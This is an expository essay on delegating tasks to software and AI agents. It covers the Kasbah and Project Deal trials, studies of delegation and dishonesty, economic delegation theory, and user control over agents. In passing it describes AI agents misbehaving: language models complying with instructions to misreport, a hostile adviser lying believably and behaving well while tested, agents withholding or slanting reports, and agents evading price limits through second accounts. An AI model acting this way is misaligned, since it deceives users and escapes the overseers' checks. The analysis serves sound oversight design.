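About ten students and one faculty member from Chavez's research group took part in that first test. Each had a hand of virtual playing cards and some fake money. For two days they bought and sold cards through agents, trying to build the best poker hand. The winner got a gift certificate for a coffee and ice cream shop.

Many users were disappointed that the agents were so simple. When Chavez asked how to improve them, most wanted more market information so they could choose better parameters. Some wanted finer control over the price curve, but to his surprise, nobody asked for more complex behavior. He concluded that people want to understand an agent well enough to control it, even if a more complicated agent would do the job well. He also concluded that this would limit Kasbah's agents more than any programming difficulty. He thought agents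 should do the routine work and leave the big decisions about price to users, at least until users had enough experience to delegate more.

In *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues give the same reason for simplifying the agents before a larger trial. Early tests suggested people might be uncomfortable delegating to an agent with complex, unpredictable behavior, particularly one that could close deals by itself.

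This is weak evidence for a general claim about users. All eleven participants came from one group of agent researchers, and the person who built the system interviewed them. They also gave opinions about complex agents after using only simple ones. Still, people who must answer for a deal plausibly want to know how their agent will reach it. This more modest conclusion agrees with Shneiderman's argument for predictable interfaces.

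Smith also left out complex strategies so that users could predict their agents' actions completely. A seller who wanted the price to depend on how many rivals were offering the same book had to watch the market and change the settings by hand, which was some of the work the seller had wanted to delegate. Smith admitted that this greatly reduced the agent's autonomy.

### The trial of October 1996

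On October 30, 1996, the Media Laboratory tried Kasbah at a one-day symposium on 171 industry guests who had never seen it before. Each guest received three objects and 50 "bits" of play money. They could trade nine kinds of goods, including mugs, watches and cameras, and at the end of the day they could buy wine at 70 bits a bottle, so prices mattered a little. They created their agents at 20 kiosks, choosing the item, the two prices and one of the three curves. Every agent had the same deadline, 5 p.m. The agents made binding deals without their users' approval and notified them afterwards by pager.

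The guests created 625 agents, and 510 of them made a deal. Each deal takes a buying agent and a selling agent, so that is about 255 deals. The organisers released extra agents near the end to get rid of leftover goods, which probably helped the success rate.

For mugs, the strategies worked roughly as expected. Among buying agents, 90% of the anxious ones made a deal, compared with 65% of the frugal ones. The anxious buyers paid about 45 bits on average, while the frugal buyers paid about 25.

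But for most other goods, frugal buying agents had the highest success rate. All else being equal, anxious agents should have succeeded more often, because they raise their offers sooner. The guests chose their own prices as well as their strategies, though, and as Chavez points out, a frugal agent with generous limits can easily beat an anxious agent with stingy ones.

The guests also changed or deleted agents an average of 6.5 times each during the day. They had fewer than four agents each, so they intervened almost twice per agent. Chavez suggests that people whose frugal agents seemed too slow may have changed the agents' prices until they got a deal. Such an agent would still have had the frugal label at 5 p.m., although its user had done much of the negotiating by hand. The researchers didn't adequately record how long each agent took to make its deal. Those times might have separated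 the effect of the curve from that of the changes.

The two accounts of the trial disagree in places. Chavez and colleagues write that most agents were anxious and very few were frugal or greedy, but in the thesis Chavez writes that cool-headed was the least popular strategy and the others were common. Chavez and colleagues also report that anxious buyers paid more for almost every good. In the thesis, Chavez states the opposite but then concludes that frugal agents tend to get better deals, so the earlier statement is probably a slip.

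At one point a guest spread a false rumor that everybody would get a free watch at the end of the day. Buyers hurried to change the prices on their watch-buying agents, and the price of watches collapsed until someone corrected the story. The agents' prices depended only on the time and the user's settings, so users had to react to news themselves.

Some guests also bought more than they could pay for. Each agent kept to its own price limit but had no information about the guest's other agents, so a guest with 50 bits could have three agents that were each free to spend 40. Some of these guests had misunderstood how their agents negotiated, some had counted on selling things first, and others had assumed they could get credit. The designers had considered letting guests link agents, so that one agent's purchase would stop the others, but left this out because they thought it would take too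 long to teach.

The trial shows that people with no training could fill in the form and get deals they were mostly happy with. It doesn't show how much difference the strategy menu made, because users chose their own strategies and kept changing the numbers. It's also unclear whether the agents saved anyone time, since some guests skipped symposium sessions to stand at the kiosks and watch everything their agents did.

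### An interview instead of a form

Kasbah's designers restricted what people could trade because describing any possible item to a computer was too difficult. Language models have made that restriction much less necessary. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco let agents built on the company's Claude models buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025.

Instead of giving participants a list of parameters to set, Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Anthropic turned the answers into a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before it starts work. One employee asked for and received an agent that haggled like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck.

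The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in ordinary language on Slack, the messaging program the company uses, without a fixed negotiation procedure. Each participant had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards, plus or minus the value of their trades. Once trading began, nobody could change an instruction or reject a deal. Anthropic doesn't recommend using agents this way outside an experiment.

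Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants exchanged only the goods traded in one of the all-Opus markets, and didn't learn which until they had answered a survey.

In the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals around 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Of those asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

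### What the words changed and what the model changed

The parallel markets allow a comparison of different models following the same person's instructions. In the two mixed markets, participants made about two more deals on average with Opus than with Haiku. When Opus sold an item in one of these markets and Haiku sold it in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. In a separate analysis of all four markets, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These are small sums, but the median item cost only $12. Anthropic warns that the four-market analysis only compares completed deals, so it may overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding promising trades.

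A seller's lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $35 when Haiku was. Opus asked for $60 and competing buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer negotiate it down. The model chose the opening price, which a seller in Kasbah would have set on the form, and that choice accounts for a good part of the difference.

The negotiating style people asked for had less visible effects. Some participants told their agents to be aggressive ("lowball at first"), while others wanted to seem kind to their coworkers. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After accounting for this, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on the price. It also found no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what aggressive buyers paid.

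Anthropic concludes that the quality of the model mattered much more than these instructions, which may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. For buyers, the estimated effect of asking for aggression was an extra 56 cents, with a p-value of 0.778. This implies a margin of error of about $4 either way, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as a better model did. The estimated effects on the chance of selling an item were similar, at 5.2 percentage points for aggressive instructions and 6.6 for Opus, and neither was significant. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but participants chose their own style, and Claude decided from the interview transcripts who counted as aggressive. Anthropic also notes some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies did affect how well their agents performed.

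Participants mostly didn't notice when they had the weaker agent. The average fairness rating was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's, and satisfaction with individual deals didn't differ significantly. In the survey, participants saw and ranked their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. At least 20 would have had to agree for the difference to be significant, so this doesn't prove that people couldn't tell. It does suggest that the difference was hard to see even when people compared both outcomes, and someone with only one agent would have no second outcome to compare.

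Project Deal was a pilot with obvious limits. Anthropic ran it on its own models, with employees who volunteered and traded with colleagues. They had $100 from the company to spend, and nobody was trying to cheat their agents. Strangers trading more valuable things might write more careful instructions, meet more hostile agents and be much less forgiving of the results.

### Limits, menus and goals compared

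A user can check a numerical limit without understanding the agent, for example by seeing whether the camera sold for less than $300. By contrast, a user who asks an agent to "negotiate hard" can see from the messages that it sounds tough, but can't easily tell whether this earned them anything. The prices people gave in their Project Deal interviews still affected the results, since higher asking prices explained nearly all of the extra money that aggressive sellers got.

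Users know more about what will happen when they choose a strategy from a menu. Someone who picks the cubic curve and understands it has chosen how the agent will behave throughout the sale, and can blame themselves if the price stays high for too long. This works because the designers narrowed the situation until a single formula could cover it. If a buyer offers a bicycle in exchange for the camera, none of the three curves applies.

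A goal stated in words covers cases that nobody listed. Claude could trade a snowboard, a folding bicycle and a day out with a dog without anyone designing a form for each. But the agent has to fill in what the user didn't say. Claude bought one participant a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had correctly inferred his taste, but nobody had told it that he didn't want a second one.

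Even Kasbah relied partly on words. In the version for trading music, users typed the title and artist they wanted, and the program compared the spelling with that of the listings. Chavez gives the example of an agent that is looking for Beethoven's ninth symphony and finds a listing for the fifth. Because the titles are spelled almost identically, the agent asks the user whether to negotiate. The agents in Project Deal could interpret far more of what people wrote, but had no way to ask them when unsure.

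Users can also combine different kinds of setting. One participant told her agent to spend up to $5 on a present for itself, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3. The limit worked as a number on Kasbah's form would have, while the agent was free to choose the present.

### How the setting changes what people ask for

The kind of setting can change what users ask for, though this comparison has so far assumed that they know what they want and only need a way to express it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people the same small task but varied how they instructed a machine to do it.

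In the first study, 597 people in the United States saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35. An honest participant would therefore earn 35 cents, and one who reported a six every time would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reporting in one of three ways:

| Condition | What the participant set | What the program settled | Honest participants |
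|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Every report | Nothing | 95% |
| Rules | What to report for each of the six possible rolls | Nothing | About 75% |
| Example data | One of three sets of past reports to learn from | When to change a roll, and by how much | About 50% |
| Goal | A position on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | Which rolls to change | About 15% |

These percentages measure what participants asked for, not what the program then reported. With rules, the program reported exactly what participants specified. With example data, it adjusted its reports partly at random, so even someone who chose the all-sixes data might not get a six every time. With the dial, it converted the setting into a target sum between 35 and 60 and changed randomly chosen rolls until it reached that sum. Participants using the dial therefore chose roughly how much to gain from lying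 without having to choose which rolls to misreport.

Köbis and colleagues argue that a dial or a set of examples made cheating easier because participants could profit without spelling out the dishonest step. To cheat by rules, a person has to write something like "if the die shows 1, report 6," which feels much like lying in person. A separate group mostly predicted correctly what the machine would do with each set of examples, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the difference. However, honesty also fell in the rules condition, where participants had to spell out everything, and the researchers hadn't expected that. They found no clear pattern in participants' moral emotions, so their explanation is plausible but not directly confirmed.

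The second study had 801 participants, and those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half delegated under each of the three methods, and the honesty rates among them were very similar.

The dial may make people look more dishonest than they are, because only one of its seven positions, at the far end, counted as honest. Someone who picked a position at random would be honest about 14% of the time, almost exactly the rate the researchers found. Their main findings held when they repeated the analysis using the size of the reported rolls instead of these categories, and they got similar results with different labels on the dial. The main findings therefore don't depend on the strict cutoff, but some participants may still have seen the middle of the dial as a reasonable compromise and not as a request to cheat. A designer faces much the same practical problem either way,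 since the dial still produced dishonest instructions.

People do not always cheat more when they use words instead of rules. In a third study, 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, and by their own classification about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating. This is about the same as with rules and far below the 85% with the dial. Outside raters put the figure at 40%, still well below the dial. A dishonest request may look bad once the user has typed it, whereas the dial required no words. People seem to cheat more when they don't have to state the dishonest step, and an interface can let them avoid stating it with a number as easily as with a vague sentence.

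To compare machines with people, Köbis and colleagues also gave the written instructions to language models and to 975 human agents, who earned more if they complied. In the die-roll task and another about declaring income for tax, people carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully. The models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. A person who wrote a dishonest instruction therefore had more control over the outcome when the agent was a machine, because many of the human agents refused.

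The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced them, so the exact rates may no longer apply. The stakes were also tiny, and neither task involved negotiation. Köbis and colleagues tried to reduce the cheating by adding warnings to the models' instructions. General reminders about honesty and fairness had little effect on most of the models in the die-roll task. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed directly after the user's request, worked best.

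## How much discretion a user should leave the agent

A fixed price, a price limit and a free hand are different ways to split a decision between someone who wants a result and an agent that knows more about the situation. Economists call the problem of choosing this split the *delegation problem*. Their models assume that the agent has goals of its own, a case Falcone and Castelfranchi set aside. The principal (here, the user) has the right to decide, but the agent has the information and wants something slightly different. The user can't pay the agent more for choosing well and can only limit the actions it may choose from. A larger set of actions lets the agent use more of what it knows, but also lets it act more on its own preferences.

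Bengt Holmström posed the problem of how much discretion to leave an agent in work from 1977 to 1984, including *On The Theory of Delegation*. According to *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004), he proved that there is a best set of decisions to let the agent choose from, but didn't work out what that set looks like. *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) solved the simplest case, which later papers use as a benchmark.

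### The standard model

The right action is a number x between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the agent sees x. The user's loss is the square of the gap between the action taken and x. The agent would like the action to be x + b, where b is the agent's *bias*, a positive number that the user knows.

If the user fixes the action in advance, the best choice is the midpoint, 1/2. The average loss is then the integral of (x − 1/2)² from 0 to 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.0833.

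With full discretion, the agent always picks x + b. This misses the user's ideal by b, so the loss is b². For b = 0.1 the loss is 0.0100, about an eighth of the loss from the fixed instruction. Full discretion beats the fixed instruction when b² is less than 1/12, which means b is below about 0.29.

Now suppose the user lets the agent choose any action up to a cap c. The agent takes x + b if that is within the cap, and otherwise takes c. The cap therefore binds whenever x is above c − b, and the average loss is

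L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

The first term covers the states in which the agent takes its preferred action, and the second is the integral of (c − x)² over the rest. The derivative of L with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. The same result follows without calculus. When the agent hits the cap, the user can infer only that x lies between c − b and 1. The best single action for that range is its midpoint, and c equals the midpoint exactly when c = 1 − b.

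Putting this cap back into the formula gives b²(1 − 2b) + (2/3)b³, which simplifies to b² − (4/3)b³. For b = 0.1 the cap is 0.9 and the loss is 0.0087.

| Bias b | Loss with fixed action | Loss with full discretion | Best cap | Loss with best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0833 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.0833 | 0.0100 | 0.90 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.0833 | 0.0400 | 0.80 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.70 | 0.0540 |
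| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.60 | 0.0747 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.50 | 0.0833 |

At b = 0.1, the cap adds little to the gain from letting the agent decide. At b = 0.3, full discretion is worse than a fixed instruction, but capped discretion cuts the fixed instruction's loss by about a third. At b = 0.5, the cap falls to 1/2 and always binds, so the agent has nothing left to decide.

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that no other rule can do better in this model, even one that involves a lottery. A user could pull the agent's choices down toward x by making higher actions riskier, but the user would bear that risk too, and it would do the user more harm than the lower choices would do good. Outside the uniform case, the best set of permitted actions may have gaps. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, give conditions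 under which it is a single unbroken range, and these hold when the user's and agent's preferences are close enough.

### A price limit on the camera

Suppose the right asking price for the camera is between $300 and $400, and the seller has no idea where. The agent knows the right price because it has studied recent sales. But it prefers quick sales, perhaps because the marketplace that supplies it earns a fee on each one, so it would always ask $10 less than the right price. This is the standard model with the bias reversed, and b = 0.1 because $10 is a tenth of the $100 range. The best limit is therefore a floor of $310.

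A fixed price of $350 typically misses the right price by about $29 (the square root of the average squared miss). The typical miss is $10 with full discretion and about $9.30 with discretion and the floor. Delegating therefore reduces the seller's typical miss by about $19 here, and adding the floor reduces it by about another 70 cents.

The best floor is also higher than the lowest price that could be right. A $310 floor makes the agent ask $10 too much when the right price is $300, but it stops the agent from asking $300 when $310 is right. Someone who filled in Kasbah's form with the lowest price they would ever accept would enter $300 and get only half the benefit of a $310 floor. Choosing $310 assumes that asking $10 too much is as bad as asking $10 too little. A seller with a deadline may disagree, since asking too little loses $10 while asking too much may lose the sale. That seller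 should set a lower floor.

How much the seller already knows matters as much as the agent's bias. If the seller can tell that the right price is between $340 and $360, a fixed price of $350 typically misses by less than $6, and an agent with a $10 bias isn't worth using. But the agent doesn't need perfect information. If its errors average out to zero, the expected loss from full discretion is b² plus the variance of those errors. With its $10 bias, the agent could typically misjudge the market by up to $27 and still beat the fixed price. Discretion helps when the agent's extra knowledge reduces the expected loss by more than its bias increases it.

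### Asking the agent for advice instead

The seller could also ask the agent for the right price and then set the price herself. If the agent answered honestly, this would be better than any form of delegation. But an agent that is biased toward a lower price, and expects the seller to follow its advice, has a reason to understate the right price. When the right price is $350, it names $340. A seller who knows about the bias adds $10. An agent that expects this correction names $330, a seller who expects that adds $20, and so on.

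Economists have shown that in this situation the agent can credibly convey only a rough range. Goltsman and colleagues proved that a user who takes advice but stays free to ignore it loses at least b(1 − b)/3 on average, even with a neutral go-between. For b = 0.1 this is 0.03, three times the loss from full discretion. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) similarly finds, in a more general setting, that delegating is better than asking for advice unless the conflict is large relative to the user's uncertainty. It also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the user worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

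Delegation has this advantage only if the user sticks to it. When the agent lists the camera at $340, the seller can infer that $350 is right and will be tempted to correct the price. If the agent expects this, the arrangement is no different from asking it for advice. Alonso and Matouschek quote earlier economists' remark that delegated rights are always "loaned, not owned." In their model, a principal deals with a long series of agents and keeps promises so that later agents will believe them. When the agent's bias is small, the best arrangement is nearly always to approve whatever the agent recommends up to a certain size. Many firms handle investment projects this way, with division managers deciding on small projects and their superiors deciding on large ones.

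How far this argument applies to software depends on whether the agent slants its reports. A Kasbah agent couldn't anticipate a correction, so its user could safely ask it for market data and then decide. A language-model agent might anticipate one and slant its reports if its training or its operator gave it a reason to, but the $10 bias alone doesn't mean it will. If an agent is biased in what it does but honest in what it reports, the main reason not to ask it for advice is the time this takes the user.

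### Formal and real authority

A user can keep the right to decide and still have little influence. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A principal with formal authority can always overrule the agent. But if she knows much less than the agent, and their aims aren't too far apart, she will approve its proposal because her own pick would probably be worse. The agent then has real authority without formal authority. The seller who approved four steps of a relisting plan without seeing the price data behind it had only formal authority.

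In their model, the two sides look for a project among several that seem identical at first, some of which would do serious harm. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent with probability e. The principal's favorite project is worth 1 to her, and the agent's favorite is worth α to her on average. Leaving aside the cost of looking, her expected value is

- E + (1 − E)eα if she keeps formal authority,
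- eα + (1 − e)E if the agent has it.

Suppose E = 0.2, e = 0.8 and α = 0.7. Keeping formal authority is worth 0.648 to the principal, and giving it away is worth 0.600. The difference comes from the 16% of cases in which both are informed and she can overrule the agent if she has kept authority. In another 64% of cases only the agent is informed, and its choice is carried out no matter who has formal authority.

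Aghion and Tirole nevertheless see a reason to give the agent the right to decide, because an agent that expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. If the agent in this example investigated harder once it had formal authority, so that e rose to 0.9, the principal would get 0.650, slightly more than by keeping control. This is plausible for employees, but it applies to software only if how hard a program investigates depends on whether it expects its user to overrule it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, think this could matter for AI systems that act strategically, though they call such applications speculative.

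The part about ignorance does not depend on that assumption. A user who is overloaded or in a hurry learns less about each proposal, and both are common among people answering approval prompts from an agent that works much faster than they do. Aghion and Tirole add that an agent may withhold useful information from a superior who could use it to overrule the agent, at least when their aims differ a lot. This would be a serious problem for a seller who knows the market only from the agent's summaries.

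Formal authority can still help an uninformed user if the agent can supply evidence the user can check. The user can then refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled out the worst options. For example, a user selling a camera could ask for links to three completed sales of the same model. The links wouldn't reveal the best price, but they would make it hard for the agent to sell the camera for far too little.

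In an intermediate arrangement, which Aghion and Tirole call *contingent delegation*, the agent acts without prior approval and the user can reverse the action afterwards, though doing so takes time or money. A sensible user reverses a mistake only when leaving it in place would be worse. This works well for a listing, which takes a minute to edit, but badly for a camera already in the mail, which is hard to get back.

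### When the user doesn't know the bias

The user has to know b to set a cap at 1 − b. Few people who use a commercial agent could name the direction of its bias, let alone the size. Participants in Anthropic's market mostly didn't notice when they had the weaker model.

Recent theory softens this requirement somewhat. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who doesn't know how likely each value of x is and judges a rule by its worst-case loss. Among rules without randomness, full discretion is then optimal for b up to 1/2, with a worst-case loss of b². A cap at 1 − b has the same worst-case loss, so adding one does not increase it. For larger b, the user should fix the action at 1/2.

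They also show that drawing the limits at random can improve the guarantee. With b = 1/2, the user might fix the action at 1/4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise let the agent choose anything from 1/2 to 1. The worst-case loss falls from 1/4 to 3/16, because the fixed action and the range do badly in different states. The best rule combines a default action, a forbidden gap just above it and a permitted range with random endpoints. For b = 0.1, however, the worst-case loss falls only from 0.0100 to about 0.009999 by their formula, so a user with a mildly biased agent has little reason to randomize.

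The same kind of rule still gives the best guarantee when the user knows only an upper limit on the bias. The user can plan for the most biased agent that seems plausible. But the right rule also depends on the direction of the bias. If the camera agent asks $10 too much instead of $10 too little, a $310 floor never affects it, and the seller needs a $390 ceiling instead.

*Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2025) studies a user who doesn't know how the agent chooses among options when it can't have its favorite. It finds that this uncertainty makes the best rule simpler: the permitted range has no gaps and sometimes no limits. The result doesn't cover the more worrying case in which the user can't tell whether the agent is trying to help. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models an AI adviser that is either aligned with its user or hostile. The hostile adviser lies, but only in ways the user would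 find believable. This disagreement can't be described by a small number b. The paper recounts earlier work in which repeated tests solve the problem, because a hostile AI either slips eventually or behaves well to avoid detection. That result assumes that the AI has imperfect recall and that the user can run enough tests.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an agent's requests for help might reveal its bias, since a badly aligned agent loses more from being corrected than a well-aligned one does. But they point out that counting requests isn't enough, because an agent could ask often about matters on which it already agrees with the user and never ask about matters on which they disagree.

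### When actions have no list or order

A cap only makes sense if the user can rank the agent's options on a single scale, as with prices. The things an agent can do with a browser and an email account can't be ranked this way. An agent with a $310 floor could list the camera at $310 and include a $60 lens for free, which leaves the seller with $250. If the seller forbids this, the agent could take shop credit, promise free repairs or describe a scratched camera as new. The seller would have had to think of each of these beforehand to rule them all out.

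An agent that can write programs also creates options that didn't exist when the user gave the instructions. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) uses the term *reach uncertainty* for a related difficulty, which is that an agent's capabilities change which problems it will face. A user who knows how well an agent handles marketplace listings may know little about how it will handle a repair dispute that arose only because the agent promised free repairs.

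The standard model also assumes that the agent can't exceed the cap. In Kasbah this was true because the program would not go past the user's price. A limit written in a language model's instructions holds only if the model interprets it correctly and then complies. A payment card with $50 on it, or a marketplace account that rejects listings under $310, is much closer to the cap in the theory. But these limits cover only the transactions that pass through them, so an agent that can open a second account or arrange a cash sale by email can get around the marketplace's minimum price.

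The assumption that actions can be listed and ordered does not hold for an agent with general access to software, and the user usually doesn't know the agent's bias either. Caps can still be enforced on particular resources, especially money, when something outside the agent applies them. Caps have a much smaller role here than in the theory, but the formula still supports keeping them, because a cap does little harm if the bias is small and is valuable if the bias turns out to be large.

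### Instructions as incomplete contracts

A *complete contingent contract* would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Economists and lawyers have long held that people can rarely write one, because they don't think of everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some of the relevant facts. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the reward functions used to train AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons, so mistakes in them are routine and largely unavoidable.

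People sometimes leave a contract term open deliberately because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. A seller does this by telling the agent to check back if nothing has sold in two weeks. Until then, someone needs the right to decide whatever the contract doesn't cover. Economic theory assigns that right to the party whose decisions on those matters affect the total value produced more. For a camera sale, this may well be the agent, but that leaves open how the user should get a fair share of the value.

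One lesson from this literature is that strong incentives for the parts of a job that the principal can measure can damage the parts she can't. Mechanics who earn a bonus for each completed repair may recommend unnecessary ones. Similarly, a seller who judges the agent only by the price gives it a reason to compromise on everything else, including whether the listing mentions the scratch. When setting a price limit, it may be better to push less hard on the price, even though the price is the easiest thing to check.

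People manage with incomplete contracts because the written terms aren't the whole contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot that earns rewards for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over, because nothing in its reward function concerns vases. A human mover on the same terms walks around it, because law and custom imply a term against breaking things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI agents will need some way to consult these outside norms. They don't want designers to build in a fixed list of norms, because the right action depends on the circumstances. The boxes might contain urgently needed medical equipment, or the vase might be sacred.

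This was a research proposal in 2018. Language models have since achieved part of it, as the agents in Anthropic's market sensibly filled many, though not all, of the gaps in their instructions. But the mover in the example also risks having to pay for the vase, losing the job or feeling ashamed. An agent that fails to disclose a scratch faces none of these consequences, even if it has learned that sellers should disclose one, and the buyer will complain to the seller.

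## Feedback and intervention while the agent works

A user sets a price floor, picks a strategy or words a goal before the agent starts. After that, the user's influence depends on what they find out about the work and what they can still change. Falcone and Castelfranchi define *control* over a delegated task as the combination of *feedback* and *intervention*. Through feedback, the user learns whether the agent is carrying out the task and whether the intended result is coming about. Through intervention, the user deals with whatever has gone wrong. A seller doesn't have control in this sense if they can read every message the camera agent sends but can't change or stop any of them, or if they can stop the agent at any moment but hear nothing about what it is doing.

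Users can get feedback by watching the agent, by reading its reports, or by noticing results such as a payment or an angry message from a buyer. Reports can come at fixed times, such as every evening, or at certain stages of the work, such as whenever a buyer makes an offer. An evening report is quick to read but comes too late to stop a sale that the agent closed at noon.

### Who does the checking

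Falcone and Castelfranchi list four ways to allocate the work of checking and correcting the agent. The user can keep this control, give it to the agent, give it to a third party, or give it up so that nobody checks. Users may make this choice without saying so or even noticing.

Four arrangements for controlling an agent while it works exist today. Users keep control when they approve each message before the agent sends it. They leave some control to the agent when they let a coding agent decide when to stop and ask a question. Control can also go to a third party, which is often another program. For example, Meta's Muse, an agent that runs errands in a person's apps, works alongside a separate security layer called Sentinel that is meant to prevent unauthorised actions, according to Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace*. Users give up control when they let an agent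 run in the background and never look at what it did.

Users can easily misjudge whether their control depends on the agent. A user who types "ask me before you do anything" keeps the decision, but relies on the agent to remember the instruction, recognise when it applies, and wait for an answer. If software outside the model blocks the action until the user clicks a button, the user doesn't depend on the agent in this way.

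### Five kinds of intervention

Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five kinds of intervention, which look like this in the camera sale:

- *Stopping*: the seller ends the sale and takes the listing down.
- *Substitution*: the seller takes over part of the work, such as the negotiation with one difficult buyer.
- *Correction*: the seller changes the task, for example by telling the agent to trade the camera for a lens.
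- *Specification or abstraction*: the seller tightens the instructions ("no pickups after dark") or loosens them ("choose the pickup time yourself").
- *Repair*: the task stays the same, but the seller adds an action it turns out to need, such as buying a replacement for the missing charger.

A user can intervene in any of these ways by messaging the agent or by acting directly on the work. For example, the seller can tell the agent to take the listing down, or can log in and delete it themselves. A message works only if the agent complies. The user can act directly without the agent's compliance, but needs access to the right account or machine and has to know what to do there.

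### Why late feedback limits intervention

Suppose the user hears about an action *f* hours after the agent takes it and needs another *i* hours to respond, and that the action becomes irreversible after *r* hours. The user can reverse it only if

f + i < r

If the agent accepts a low offer at noon and a courier collects the camera at five, the seller has five hours to cancel, so *r* is five hours. That is plenty of time if the seller is notified immediately and checks their phone within an hour, but if they first learn of the sale from a report at eight in the evening, they can only complain, even with full authority over the sale.

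For some actions *r* is zero. Once the agent has sent someone the seller's address, no notification can arrive fast enough to undo the disclosure. An approval prompt avoids this problem because it gives the user feedback on an action before the agent takes it.

Feedback about a strategy is often slower than feedback about an action. If the agent holds the price at $400 for 28 days and then cuts it to $300, the seller sees four weeks without a sale whether the plan is working or failing. By the time the seller can tell the difference, only two days are left to try anything else.

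### What the usual controls act on

Current agents offer several controls, and most of them provide only part of what control requires.

| Control | What it acts on | Feedback it provides | Intervention it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | A single action | A description of the action beforehand | Refusal |
| Standing permission | All actions of one type | None | Withdrawal of the permission |
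| Spending limit | One part of the outcome, the cost | None until the agent reaches it | An automatic block |
| Activity log | Single actions | A record afterwards | None |
| Stop command | The whole strategy, by ending it | None | An end to further actions |
| Undo | Single actions, and through them the outcome | None | Reversal, while it is still possible |

Permission prompts also show the user what the agent is doing, so a user who grants a standing permission such as "always allow" loses that feedback. A log can make up for this, but only if the user reads it in time to intervene.

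A spending limit can apply to each purchase or to the total. A limit of $20 per purchase restricts only single actions, so an agent could still spend $600 over thirty purchases. Limiting the total to $100 restricts the outcome, even if the user never finds out what the agent was buying.

None of the six lets the user replace one strategy with another. A stop command ends the agent's strategy without supplying a new one, and refusing actions one by one doesn't show what is wrong with the plan. To change the strategy, the user has to see the plan before or during the work and be able to send a correction that the agent follows.

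### What people allow in advance

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how people use standing permissions. They recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant on a website built for the study. Each participant answered 20 questions in which the assistant needed personal data for a job such as booking a trip. For each piece of data, they could choose "always share", "share but ask next time", "don't share but ask next time" or "never share". In five questions, the assistant also requested data that the job didn't require. Every question came with a warning that this might happen, and the researchers began the study by asking participants about their privacy concerns to make them more careful.

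| Domain | Always share | Never share |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% |
| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% |
| All | 33.8% | 10.7% |

Participants were most willing to share entertainment data and least willing to share financial data, but the domain alone is a poor guide to what they will share. Within travel, they chose "always share" for 44% of requests involving their calendar and only 18% of those involving their cloud storage, which held passport scans and visas. A single permission for "travel" would therefore cover data that people want to treat differently.

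Participants were worse at recognising which data a job required. Only about 19% made the appropriate choice for at least 90% of the data they were asked about, and nobody did so for all of it. They shared too much far more often than too little. When participants believed an unnecessary piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that many users believe the agent even when it is wrong. It could also mean that participants misjudged the job on their own, since the figure covers data they had judged necessary, but in either case asking for their permission didn't protect them.

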